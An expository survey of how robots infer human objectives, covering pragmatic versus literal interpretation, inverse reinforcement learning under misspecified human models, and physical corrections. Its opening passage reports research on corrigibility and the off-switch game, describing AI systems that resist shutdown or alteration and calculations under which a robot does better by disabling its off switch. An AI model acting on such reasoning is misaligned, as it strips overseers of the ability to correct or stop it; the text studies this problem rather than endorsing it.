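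AI safety researchers more often use "corrigible" in a different sense. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to correct it, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures (or at least reports the damage), and keeps itself correctable as it changes or builds other systems. They worried that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off or altered, because it could achieve more of its present goal by carrying on unchanged. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) concentrates on the narrower aim of a system that shuts down on request and does not try to prevent the request, but is otherwise good at its job.

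The robot in the block game has no off switch and can only put its block at the side or on top. If the person decides she doesn't want a fourth block, she can't stop the robot. If she wants a third shape that the designers left off its list, the robot will read her move as a request for one of the two listed shapes, and it may be completely certain of this wrong interpretation.

Soares and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the idea that uncertainty about the objective is enough to make a system correctable. They imagine a system that tries to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Such a system accepts correction on the questions its programmers left open, but not on mistakes in how they set up the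 problem.

The two meanings are closest when the correction is itself a press of the off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to serve a person's objective, doesn't know exactly what it is, and treats her use of the switch as evidence about it. Suppose the robot thinks a planned action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 1 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. The expected value is 0.2 if the robot goes ahead, but 0.6 if it lets her decide and she never makes a mistake, because she will stop it whenever the action is bad. The robot therefore has a good reason not to disable the switch.

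If she makes the wrong decision 40 per cent of the time, though, letting her decide is also worth only 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.2, and with any more mistakes the robot does better by disabling the switch. If it is certain its plan is good, even a few mistakes make disabling the switch the better choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves more generally that a robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch, but that with a human who makes mistakes, it will leave the switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

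This kind of obedience depends on the robot's prior and on how much it trusts the person's judgement. Carey and Everitt (2023) point out in *Human Control* that a robot in an assistance game may ignore instructions if the human is less rational or the prior is inaccurate. They define an obedient system as one that is certain to shut down when told to, whatever it believes. They prove that people are on average no worse off for having an obedient system if stopping it is always safe and the human asks for shutdown whenever letting it continue would do more harm than stopping it.

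Pragmatic reading helps with one of these problems, a prior that is badly wrong but not zero, and only if the person signals very reliably. It gives the robot no separate reason to obey her.

### How many goals can one action tell apart?

In an action-separable game, every goal needs at least one action of its own, so there can't be more goals than actions, which is a severe restriction. In the Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built, a player has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment, and there are vastly more possible houses. The assistant therefore couldn't work out which house to build from a single block, and the builder can only narrow down the possibilities one block at a time.

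Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the term *split leverage* for cases where an action still fits several goals after H2's reasoning. They leave these cases, and a multi-step version of the algorithm, to future work. A household robot would often face split leverage. For example, someone who takes eggs out of the fridge has ruled out toast and jam, but she might still want an omelette, pancakes or a cake.

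They test the method only on the block game, and only with simulated players. In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, even people told to show a goal often took the less clear route, and the block game requires something subtler. Anyone who wants the squat shape will put her block at the side without thinking about the robot. But that placement signals the squat shape only if people who want an L reliably avoid the side to make their goal clear to the robot. Someone who wants an L but hasn't thought of this will put her block there half the time. Milli and Dragan argue that a literal robot is the safer choice when the designer can't tell which kind of person it will meet.

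## Mistaking ordinary action for teaching, and the reverse

A robot can misjudge whether a person is teaching in two ways. A literal robot may miss part of what a pedagogic human is trying to show it, and a pragmatic robot may read a message into something a literal human did without thinking about the robot. Milli and Dragan proved that, on any task, the pragmatic robot's mistake does at least as much harm as the literal robot's.

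### Four pairs in order

Milli and Dragan treat the human and the robot as players in a game where both receive the same payoff, U. This could be the reward they earn together or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Two kinds of human and two kinds of robot make four pairs, which the proof puts in order (the human comes first in each bracket):

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

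There is one step for each sign:

- The pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't raise the payoff.
- The pedagogic human chooses her actions to help a literal robot, so by definition she does at least as well with it as a literal human would.
- The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot can't raise the payoff.

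The mismatched pairs are the second and the last, which gives the result.

The proof assumes more about the robot than about the human. The robot must respond perfectly to the kind of person it expects, so its model of her must be right, including its prior. The human can make any mistakes, as long as the literal robot does at least as well from her teaching as it would have if she had simply done the task. This condition fails if her attempt to teach only confuses the robot.

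The ranking does not specify the size of the differences, which can be zero. In the grass example, the two robots always make the same guess, so neither mistake makes the guess worse.

It also isn't enough to determine which robot to build. The pragmatic robot is in both the best and the worst pair, so the choice depends on how much it gains with pedagogic people, how much it loses with literal ones, and how many of each it will meet.

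### The cost of each mistake in the block game

The block game from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrates these differences. The averages below are not in their paper but follow from its payoffs. Suppose 20 per cent of people want the squat shape, the robot knows this (b = 0.2), and everyone is perfectly rational.

As before, everyone who wants the squat shape puts her block at the side, and so do half of the literal people who want the L. If the block is at the side, the literal robot completes an L and the pragmatic robot completes the squat shape. If it is on top, both complete an L. The right shape earns 2 points and the wrong one earns 0.

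| Human | Robot | Points if she wants the squat shape | Points if she wants the L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The averages weight the two shapes by how common they are. In the last row, for example, 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

If a share q of people are pedagogic, the pragmatic robot averages 2q + 1.2(1 − q), while the literal robot averages 1.6 whatever q is. The two are equal at q = 1/2, so the pragmatic robot does better if more than half of people are pedagogic.

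When b is below 1/3, the break-even share is (1 − 3b) / (1 − b). If 5 per cent of people want the squat shape, about 89 per cent of people would have to be pedagogic to justify the pragmatic robot. If 30 per cent want it, 14 per cent would be enough. The share is so high for a rare goal because most literal people who put a block at the side want the common goal. When b is above 1/3, the two robots place their blocks the same way.

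The averages don't show who gets the wrong shape. The literal robot always gets the shape wrong for people who want the squat one, whereas the pragmatic robot gets it wrong half the time for literal people who want the L. A designer who cared most about the worst-served group might therefore choose the pragmatic robot even if nobody were pedagogic.

### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, in which some people had simply played the game and others had also tried to show a partner which colours were safe. A simulated robot watched each demonstration and guessed which of eight reward functions was the true one. A literal version of the robot assumed people were Boltzmann-rational, while a pragmatic version assumed they also earned a bonus whenever a literal robot's belief in the true reward function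 increased. Both models used the settings that Ho's team had found best matched people's behaviour.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, so the data do not show that the literal robot is better for teachers, but they also show no benefit from the pragmatic reading in the situation it was designed for. The pragmatic robot did better, as expected, with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

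Perhaps some of the people who were supposed to teach did not. When Milli and Dragan compared the two models person by person, the pedagogic model fit 70.0 per cent of the teaching group better, and the literal model fit 89.7 per cent of the other group better. They then simulated a teaching group in which only 70 per cent of people followed the pedagogic model. The pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

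People might also switch between teaching and playing from one move to the next. In a second simulation, each person chose each move from the pedagogic model with probability α and from the literal model otherwise. A single α of 0.5 best fitted the teaching group. When every simulated person had this value, the pragmatic robot was right 97 per cent of the time. When each had the value that best fitted one real person, its accuracy again fell to 90 per cent. Differences between people therefore reduced the robot's accuracy more than their using the pedagogic model for only half their moves on average.

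Neither simulation fully explains the result, because a pragmatic robot with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways Milli and Dragan did not identify, and the literal robot handled these better.

Mixing just 1 per cent of one model into the other fitted people's moves far better than either model alone. Such a small addition can help that much only if each model alone gives almost no probability to some of the moves people actually made, and such moves can make a robot confident in a wrong answer.

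The simulated observers in Ho and colleagues' *Communication in Action* allowed for occasional random moves, which limits this kind of damage. Pragmatic interpretation had a small advantage in that study's coloured-tile game, both for human observers and, broadly, for simulated ones. The two analyses scored observers differently, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, the literal robot's success with real teachers may depend partly on how the pragmatic model handles unexpected actions.

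### Why a better prediction can give a worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pragmatic robot by giving it a more accurate model of people, the move-by-move mixture. The mixture predicted the teaching group's behaviour much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve.

Milli and Dragan use a nine-item example to show that one model can predict actions better than another but infer objectives worse. In a kitchen version of their abstract example, a robot sees someone make tea three times and soup six times, and each time it sees her pick up one thing. She uses tea bags only for tea, tins only for soup, and mugs for both.

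| | Tea bag | Mug | Tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times seen when she wanted tea | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Times seen when she wanted soup | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Probability if tea, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability if soup, model 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability if soup, model 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 exactly matches what she did, while model 2 reverses the mug and the tin for soup. The probability of all nine actions is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ under model 1 and (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ under model 2, so model 1 makes them four times as likely.

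Now suppose that the robot has to infer the meal and starts out thinking tea and soup equally likely. With either model, a tea bag or a tin settles the question, and only the mug leaves any doubt. Model 1 treats a mug as equally good evidence for both meals. It therefore gives the correct meals on the three mug occasions a combined probability of (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 takes a mug to mean soup with probability 2/3. She wanted tea on one of those occasions and soup on two, so the result is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, or 0.148. The model that predicts her behaviour worse is better at inferring what she wants. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3. That would give 8/81, which is less than 1/8, and the example would fail. There are only two such occasions, so the exponent should be 2.)

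The example works because the robot's prior is wrong. She wanted soup twice as often as tea, but the robot assigned them equal probability, and model 2's error about mugs happens to cancel this out. With the right prior, model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and model 2 would score 16/125 (0.128), so the better predictor would again score higher.

On average, no model can infer objectives better than a perfectly accurate model of people with the right prior, but nobody has such a model. When two models are both wrong, one may predict actions better because it captures habits unrelated to the objective, such as how often someone retraces her steps, yet misjudge the few choices that distinguish one objective from another.

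Milli and Dragan mention fitting a model directly to the inferences the robot has to make. This is harder to compute, because the probability of one objective depends on how well the model explains the action under every other objective. They also suggest working on the human side of the problem, since simpler robots might be easier for people to teach.

### Does a pragmatic robot give people more control?

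Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan's doubts by focusing on the person's control rather than the accuracy of the robot's model. They argue that even when its model of the person is inaccurate, a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to her actions, which gives her more influence over the outcome. They add that this reduces the overconfidence of literal robots.

The block game partly supports them. At b = 0.2, a person with the literal robot gets an L whatever she does. The pragmatic robot always puts its block at the side, so her block alone decides the shape.

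This influence can also protect people from a robot with a bad prior. Suppose 40 per cent of people want the squat shape, but the robot still believes that only 20 per cent do. If everyone is literal, the pragmatic robot now averages 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points, while the literal robot averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The ranking reverses because the proof assumed that the robot's prior was right.

But a person can only use this influence if she knows she has it. At the original 20 per cent, a pragmatic robot gives literal people the wrong shape 40 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the literal robot. A literal person who wants an L may happen to put her block at the side, not realising that the pragmatic robot will take this as a request for the squat shape.

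Pragmatic reading also does not reduce overconfidence with literal people. When a literal person puts her block at the side, the right probability for the squat shape is 1/3, but the pragmatic robot puts it at 1.

The argument for control is stronger if the person and the robot work together repeatedly. Someone who gets the squat shape when she wanted an L can try putting her block on top next time. With the literal robot, someone who wants the squat shape has no better move to discover, at least until the robot's prior changes. People sometimes adjust like this, as many of Sophie's trainers did when their messages about objects seemed to have no effect. But nobody has yet tested whether people would work out the code in the block game.

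### Working out whether the person is teaching

A designer doesn't have to make the same assumption about everyone. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a self-driving car following a car that slows down. The driver in front may be showing the robot that it should slow down too, or she may be inviting it to overtake. They propose that the robot treat her way of teaching, φ, as a second unknown and infer it together with her objective:

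P(θ, φ | action) ∝ P(action | θ, φ) × P(θ, φ)

In the block game, φ is either pedagogic or literal. Suppose half of people are pedagogic, regardless of which shape they want, and b is again 0.2. The table shows how a single block changes the robot's belief about both unknowns.

| What she wants and how she acts | Before | After a block at the side | After a block on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squat shape, pedagogic | 10% | 25% | 0% |
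| Squat shape, literal | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| L, pedagogic | 40% | 0% | 67% |
| L, literal | 40% | 50% | 33% |

After she puts a block at the side, the robot considers the two shapes equally likely. It also lowers its probability that she is pedagogic from 50 per cent to 25, because most pedagogic people want the L and would have put the block on top. If the pair start over with the same goal and she chooses the side again, the probability of the squat shape rises to 67 per cent.

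On the first attempt, this robot can do no better than the fixed robot that suits the population. Its uncertainty helps only if it meets the same person several times and she keeps acting the same way.

Losey and O'Malley's simulations followed the same pattern. In one, a person points to a screw that counts as short, and the robot sorts ten screws into short and long. She may have deliberately chosen the longest short screw to show where the boundary is, in which case the robot should treat every longer screw as long. But if she picked a short screw at random, some of the longer ones are probably short too.

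After one round, a robot that inferred the person's strategy did exactly as well as one that always averaged over the two possibilities. Over several rounds it made fewer mistakes than that robot, and fewer than robots that assumed everyone used the same strategy. In another run, 90 per cent of the simulated people pointed deliberately, but the robot initially gave the two strategies equal probability. It still approached the performance of an ideal robot that knew each person's strategy from the start.

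A larger simulation used grids in which people's demonstrations leaned, to varying degrees, towards squares with high or low rewards. The robot that inferred this leaning lost less reward than robots that assumed one extreme or the other, even when the simulated people also made some completely random moves. But Losey and O'Malley did not compare it with a robot that assumed no leaning, the standard assumption in IRL, so the simulation does not show that inferring the leaning works better than standard IRL.

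Apart from their random moves, these simulated people used only strategies that the robot was designed to consider. Real people in the coloured-tile game did not always follow such strategies, which may be why a mixed model did not help Milli and Dragan's robot.

*Communication in Action* tests a similar idea on real demonstrations. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that inferred both the hidden facts of the game and whether the demonstrator was trying to communicate them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the observer's average belief that the demonstrator was communicating was higher for the showing group, by 0.09 with the coloured tiles and 0.17 with the jumper tiles, and both differences were statistically reliable. The larger difference may reflect the risks that people took with the jumper tiles, which are hard to explain if nobody is watching. But these are differences between group averages,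 and a robot would still have considerable doubt about whether any one person was communicating, especially with the coloured tiles.

In the jumper game, the uncertain observer's belief in the right answer was 0.09 higher for the showing group than for the doing group. The difference was 0.08 for a literal observer and 0.11 for a pragmatic one.

People often remove the doubt by announcing that they are about to teach, as the experimenter with the magnetic block did. Ho and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator could plan such cues, first making it clear that she wants to communicate and then doing so. A robot could treat a greeting or a look as evidence about φ in the same calculation, and would probably learn more from it than from a slightly odd route across a grid.

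### When a person pushes the robot

A similar question arises when someone pushes a robot arm. Engineers have usually treated a push as a disturbance. Under the most common method, *impedance control*, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so she has to keep pushing if the plan was wrong.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue that when a person pushes a robot, the push is often a correction. Pushing takes effort, so a person who does it presumably thinks the robot has the wrong objective. Their robot estimates the whole path she would have preferred, compares it with its own, and changes its objective to match. If she pushes the cup it is carrying closer to one table, the robot will also carry it closer to the next.

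This is not strictly pragmatic reading, because a push that lowers a cup has an ordinary purpose and a literal robot can learn from it too. But in both cases the robot has to decide whether to treat an action as information about what she wants, and it can be wrong either way.

In the first of two studies, ten people corrected a robot arm that tipped a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from them. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for an arm that used impedance control. They did not find it any more predictable. The researchers had told everyone to correct the arm, so the study shows the effect of ignoring real corrections but not the effect of learning from accidental bumps.

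A person who deliberately pushes a cup down towards the table may also tilt it by accident, and a robot that learns from everything will conclude that she wants it tilted. Losey and colleagues therefore tried a robot that learned only from the feature of the task that had changed most. In their simulation, a person who tended to pull the cup towards herself by mistake had to correct the robot that learned from everything at 5.2 time steps on average, and the selective one at 3.6. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two robots did equally well.

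Twelve people then tried both versions on a real arm. The selective version changed its objective in the wrong direction less often. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, it learned a more accurate objective. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the correct angle better but learned the height less well. People spent about as much time and force correcting each version. Here too, reducing one error increases the other, because the filter that removes accidental lessons also removes some intended ones.

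More recent systems try to detect deliberate contact as it happens. *MOMO* (2026), a framework for teaching robots by touch, speech and a graphical interface, estimates the forces along the whole arm and ignores any below 7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700-gram object. It then checks each direction separately for signs of intention, adopts the position the person has pushed the arm to in the directions where it finds them, and keeps its own plan in the others. The detector needs contact, so the designers switch off the robot's collision stop while the detector is running, which removes a reaction that would protect someone who bumped into the robot by accident.

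In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot helping to take a computer apart could not see an obstacle because something blocked its camera. A person nudged it briefly, once or several times, and the robot changed course and reached its goal. The push was clearly deliberate, but the person might have wanted only to prevent a collision. A force sensor can help to tell a firm push from noise, but it can't show whether the person wants the robot to behave differently in future.

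It is also ambiguous when a person doesn't push the robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) points out that many learning methods assume people step in only when a robot is about to make a mistake, and that some treat the absence of a correction as approval. The paper questions whether people can judge accurately when a correction is needed, and notes that the robot's behaviour may affect how readily they intervene.

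Not all teaching starts with a mistake by the robot, either. When Hilpert and colleagues asked people how they would help a learning robot, some responded to steady improvement, or to a robot that was already "doing very well". A robot that looked for teaching only in corrections would miss this teaching.

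## The limits of assuming that people act rationally

A robot can judge correctly whether a person is teaching it and still misread her, because either way it needs a model of how she chooses. In the Boltzmann model, a single number, β, covers everything that can go wrong between wanting something and doing it. Mistakes happen at random, and costly ones are rarer than cheap ones. Real mistakes have causes, and a household robot would meet at least these four:

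| Departure | What she does | What a robot may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Means to wash a jumper at 30 degrees but presses the button for 60 | She wants hot washes |
| Systematic bias | Buys an exercise bike, and every evening puts off riding it until tomorrow | She likes owning the bike and dislikes riding it |
| Limited planning | Loads the plates without thinking about the big pot, which then doesn't fit, and washes the pot by hand | She prefers to wash the pot by hand |
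| False belief | Makes coffee from her usual jar, which somebody has refilled with decaffeinated | She is avoiding caffeine |

The formula describes the slip quite well. She presses the right button far more often than the wrong one, so the robot soon corrects any wrong conclusion it draws from an occasional hot wash. She repeats the other three mistakes whenever the same situation arises, so watching for longer only makes the robot surer of the wrong objective. In the tea and soup example, with β at 1, one reach for the kettle raised the robot's belief in tea from 50 to 73 per cent. If reaching for the coffee jar is equally informative, five mornings of it will make the robot 99.3 per cent sure that she is avoiding caffeine. Lowering β to 0.1 only delays that level of certainty until the fiftieth morning.

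The exercise bike example is adapted from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025), which uses a gym membership. Suppose that buying the bike gives her a reward of −1, riding it gives −16, and the benefit afterwards gives 30. She discounts *hyperbolically*, here dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t. In the shop, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys the bike. At home, the ride is due now and is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she watches television.

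Standard IRL assumes *exponential* discounting, in which every step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, γ. Only exponential discounting rules out changes of mind like hers, but research on human behaviour favours hyperbolic discounting.

People with these wishes could still act differently. A *resolute* person sticks to the plan she made in the shop and rides the bike. A *naive* one buys it but doesn't ride it. A *sophisticated* one foresees that she won't ride it and doesn't buy it. The robot can't infer the wish from the purchase without knowing which type of person it is watching, and even that is not enough. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, her reward function could be replaced by another that leaves her behaviour unchanged but changes the best plan for someone who discounts the first step of delay differently. A robot meant to help her do what she would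 choose if she were consistent could not work out that choice from her behaviour alone, however long it watched.

### Seeing what she sees

*Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) describes a humanoid robot, Leonardo, that could account for one sort of false belief. Leonardo kept two sets of beliefs about the objects in front of it. One set used everything its cameras detected, and the other used only what the person opposite could see, given her position and any barriers in the way. If she saw a lit button, and someone then moved it behind a barrier where it turned off, Leonardo recorded that the button was off and that she thought it was on.

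In their demonstration, a person taught Leonardo to turn on all four buttons on a table, though barriers hid the two blue ones from her. She turned on the green button, and Leonardo first guessed that the task was to turn on that button. When it tried this, she said "Not quite" and demonstrated again. From her side of the table, she now seemed to be teaching it to turn on any button. From Leonardo's side, two buttons were still off, so she seemed to be teaching it to turn on only the ones that both of them could see. Because the two lessons differed, Leonardo pointed at a hidden button and gave her a questioning look. She took down the barrier and confirmed that the blue buttons counted too.

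The question matters as much as the second set of beliefs, since she might really have wanted the hidden buttons left alone. Breazeal and colleagues report one scenario and no trials with a range of teachers, so we know that the method can work but not how often it does. Line of sight also explains only some false beliefs. The coffee drinker, for example, is mistaken even though she can see her jar. Breazeal and colleagues suggest that Leonardo could also learn from someone who twists a control that needs pushing, if it could model her mistake, but it would first have to find out what she believed about the control.

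### Many minds for one behaviour

Perhaps the designer need not choose a model of human error at all, and the robot could learn the errors and the objective together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that watching people can never be enough for this. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all her biases and blind spots. Their argument runs as follows:

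1. Her behaviour is the joint product of a planner and a reward function, and the robot observes only the behaviour. Suppose, generously, that it knows what she would do in every possible situation.
2. For any reward function at all, some planner turns it into exactly this behaviour. If she makes tea every morning, she may like tea and plan well, or she may hate tea and plan perfectly badly. She may also want nothing and make tea automatically.
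3. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation (Occam's razor) does not help. To turn a good planner who likes tea into a terrible planner who hates it, a programmer only has to add two minus signs. The automatic tea-maker is about as simple as an explanation can get, because every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and this one contains hardly anything else.
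5. The explanation we would accept is more complicated, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how bad they are.

The second step has a one-line proof. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the fourth for any programming language in which operations such as changing a sign take little code. The fifth is a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that an account of human bias needs a lot of detail (an irrelevant number seems to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine) and that people often disagree about which choices are irrational. But the tie between loving tea and hating it doesn't depend on the fifth step, and a robot that broke the tie the wrong way would keep tea from someone who loves it.

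A robot can resolve much of the ambiguity in ordinary IRL by watching a rational person in many different environments, but here more environments don't necessarily help.

The robots in the earlier sections avoid this problem because their designers have already chosen the planner. If β is above zero, a Boltzmann-rational person takes better actions more often, so someone who makes tea every morning can't hate it. Armstrong and Mindermann think some such assumption is unavoidable, and call it a *normative assumption* because it concerns what counts as acting sensibly. They are not pessimistic about finding one. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions, and a modest set of them might be enough for a robot.

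Evidence from inside the person's head could also break the tie. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has a strong hand at poker while Bob is betting as if his were stronger. She matches his bet. She may want money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confidence that she will lose. If we could read the procedure she followed, we would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represented the cards, and that is hard to find in a brain. Asking her doesn't solve the problem either, because her answer is more behaviour, and the robot has to assume that she is answering honestly.

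In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and others tested whether a system could learn human biases from modest assumptions. They trained a neural network to act as the human planner. One version learned from tasks whose reward was already known, and the other started as a nearly rational planner and adjusted itself to fit the behaviour. They concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan describe the gain over assuming Boltzmann-rationality as very limited. Shah's team attributed the limited gain to the network being a more brittle planner than an exact one.

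### How wrong a model can be

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so a designer needs to know which errors matter. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked this out for the standard models, assuming the robot has unlimited data.

A wrong β does no harm in that setting. If her β is 1 and the robot assumes 2, it will infer that everything matters to her half as much as it really does, but it will still rank every possible plan in the right order. No other error in the Boltzmann model is sure to leave the whole ranking intact. (With only a few actions to go on, a wrong β still matters a good deal.)

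If the robot only has to identify the best plans, the Boltzmann model still works even when her behavior doesn't fit the formula. It is enough that, in every situation, she takes the best action most often and has some chance of taking each of the others. She meets this condition with the washing machine, where she usually presses the right button, but not with the bike, the pot or the coffee jar, where she usually makes the mistake.

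By contrast, Skalse and Abate found that even the smallest error in γ or in the *dynamics*, the robot's model of how the world responds to actions, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward is roughly right. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means that they rank all plans alike and 1 means that they are opposites. They prove that, with such an error, no limit below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred and true rewards holds in general.

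The reason is that rewards and penalties can cancel out under one value of γ but not under another. Suppose a reward function gives her a reward of 900 for entering the hall and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. If γ is 0.9, the penalty is worth 900 at the moment she enters, so the two cancel and the hall has no effect on her choices. A robot that assumes this γ therefore can't rule out this reward and penalty. But if γ is really 0.89, the penalty is worth only 890, and every visit to the hall yields a net reward of 10, which might outweigh everything she cares about. A robot that had adopted this reward function and then planned with the correct γ could end up leading her into the hall again and again.

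The same trick works with chance events. If she spills one tray in ten, a payment of 900 for each spill and a charge of 100 for each tray she doesn't spill cancel out on average. If the true rate is 11 per cent, she earns an average of 99 − 89 = 10 per tray.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every reward function, but they don't show how often a robot would go wrong in practice. Skalse and Abate report that their analysis stays largely the same when they generalise it, for instance to allow for restrictions on which reward functions the robot considers. However, nobody wants trays to be spilled, and a robot that considers only whether a person wants tea or soup never considers a reward for spilling them.

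Small errors in the robot's record of her behaviour can be just as damaging. Someone who makes tea 50.1 per cent of the time barely prefers it to soup, and a slight miscount would lead the robot to infer that she prefers soup. Every model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward has this weakness. But the proof relies on people who barely prefer one option to the other, and they presumably lose little when the robot is wrong.

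Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion from stronger assumptions. They assume that a single reward function fits the data best and that the fit gets steadily worse for reward functions farther from it, a condition called strong log-concavity. On average, the squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2D/c, where D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's in the situations the person encounters, and c measures how sharply the fit gets worse.

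Hong and colleagues also show that keeping the error in γ or in the dynamics small limits how large D can be, but the limit can be very loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and a γ of 0.9, misjudging the chance of an outcome by one percentage point gives a limit of 16. A model that picks among the four actions at random has a D of at most 1.4, so a limit of 16 gives no useful guarantee.

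Hong and colleagues find that, without log-concavity, a tiny error in the robot's model of a person can make the inferred objective badly wrong if actions vary continuously, as pushes do. To prove it, they construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model only in a very narrow band around the exact actions the robot saw. They think such a case is unlikely in practice.

They also had ten people steer a simulated lunar lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had travelled far enough sideways, so a robot that expected good pilots would be wrong about where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the robot's model more like the players, the error in the inferred landing place shrank steadily. This is encouraging, but the robot had only one number to infer, and its model improved by moving straight towards a copy of the players' own behaviour.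 A designer has no such copy, and a model that gets better at prediction in some other way may get worse at inference, as Milli and Dragan found.

Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be numerically similar and still lead to very different behaviour. They also object that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it doesn't.

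### What irrational people give away

A perfectly rational person always takes the better option, whether it is better by a little or a lot, so her choice between two drinks reveals which she prefers but not how strongly. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses the worse option less often when the gap between the options is larger, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how strong her preference is.

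Chan and colleagues found that many systematic biases can help in a similar way. They simulated people with various biases and gave the robot the correct model of each. In one task, a driver with one of four possible sets of preferences had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all drove in much the same way, and the probability the robot gave to the right preferences typically ended at its starting value of 25 per cent. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged if they didn't. With these drivers, the probability typically rose to 50 per cent.

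This depends on knowing the bias. When the robot treated a biased person as Boltzmann-rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its prior. In the gridworld, for example, a short-sighted person went for a small reward nearby because she hadn't looked far enough ahead to see a larger one, and the robot inferred that the larger one was worth little to her. A robot that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

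Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate something to a robot, though they did not try it. Acting this way would be pedagogic, since the person gives up some reward to make her wishes clearer.

### Attempts at repair

One approach is to build limited planning into the model. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Tan Zhi-Xuan and others modelled a person who thinks a little way ahead, acts on what she has worked out so far, and then thinks again. Their program infers her goal and her unfinished plan together, and extends its guesses as she acts. Such an observer could explain the plates and the pot by inferring that she wants everything clean but hadn't thought about the pot when she loaded the plates. In their experiments, the program inferred goals more accurately than Bayesian IRL, including from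 plans that failed or involved turning back. Five years later, the human model used to train AssistanceZero also included some planning.

Another approach keeps the Boltzmann formula but has the robot estimate β as it goes. Andreea Bobu and others did this in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), with a robot arm that people corrected by pushing it. If a push served none of the objectives on the robot's list well, the robot treated this as a sign that the list might be incomplete, lowered its estimate of β, and learned little from the push. In a user study, this reduced unintended learning.

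Estimating β helps when behaviour fits none of the candidate objectives, but a false belief can produce behaviour that fits the wrong one perfectly. Someone who goes to a jar of decaffeinated coffee every morning, believing it to be regular, would seem to prefer decaffeinated. The robot would raise its estimate of β and become more confident in the wrong objective.

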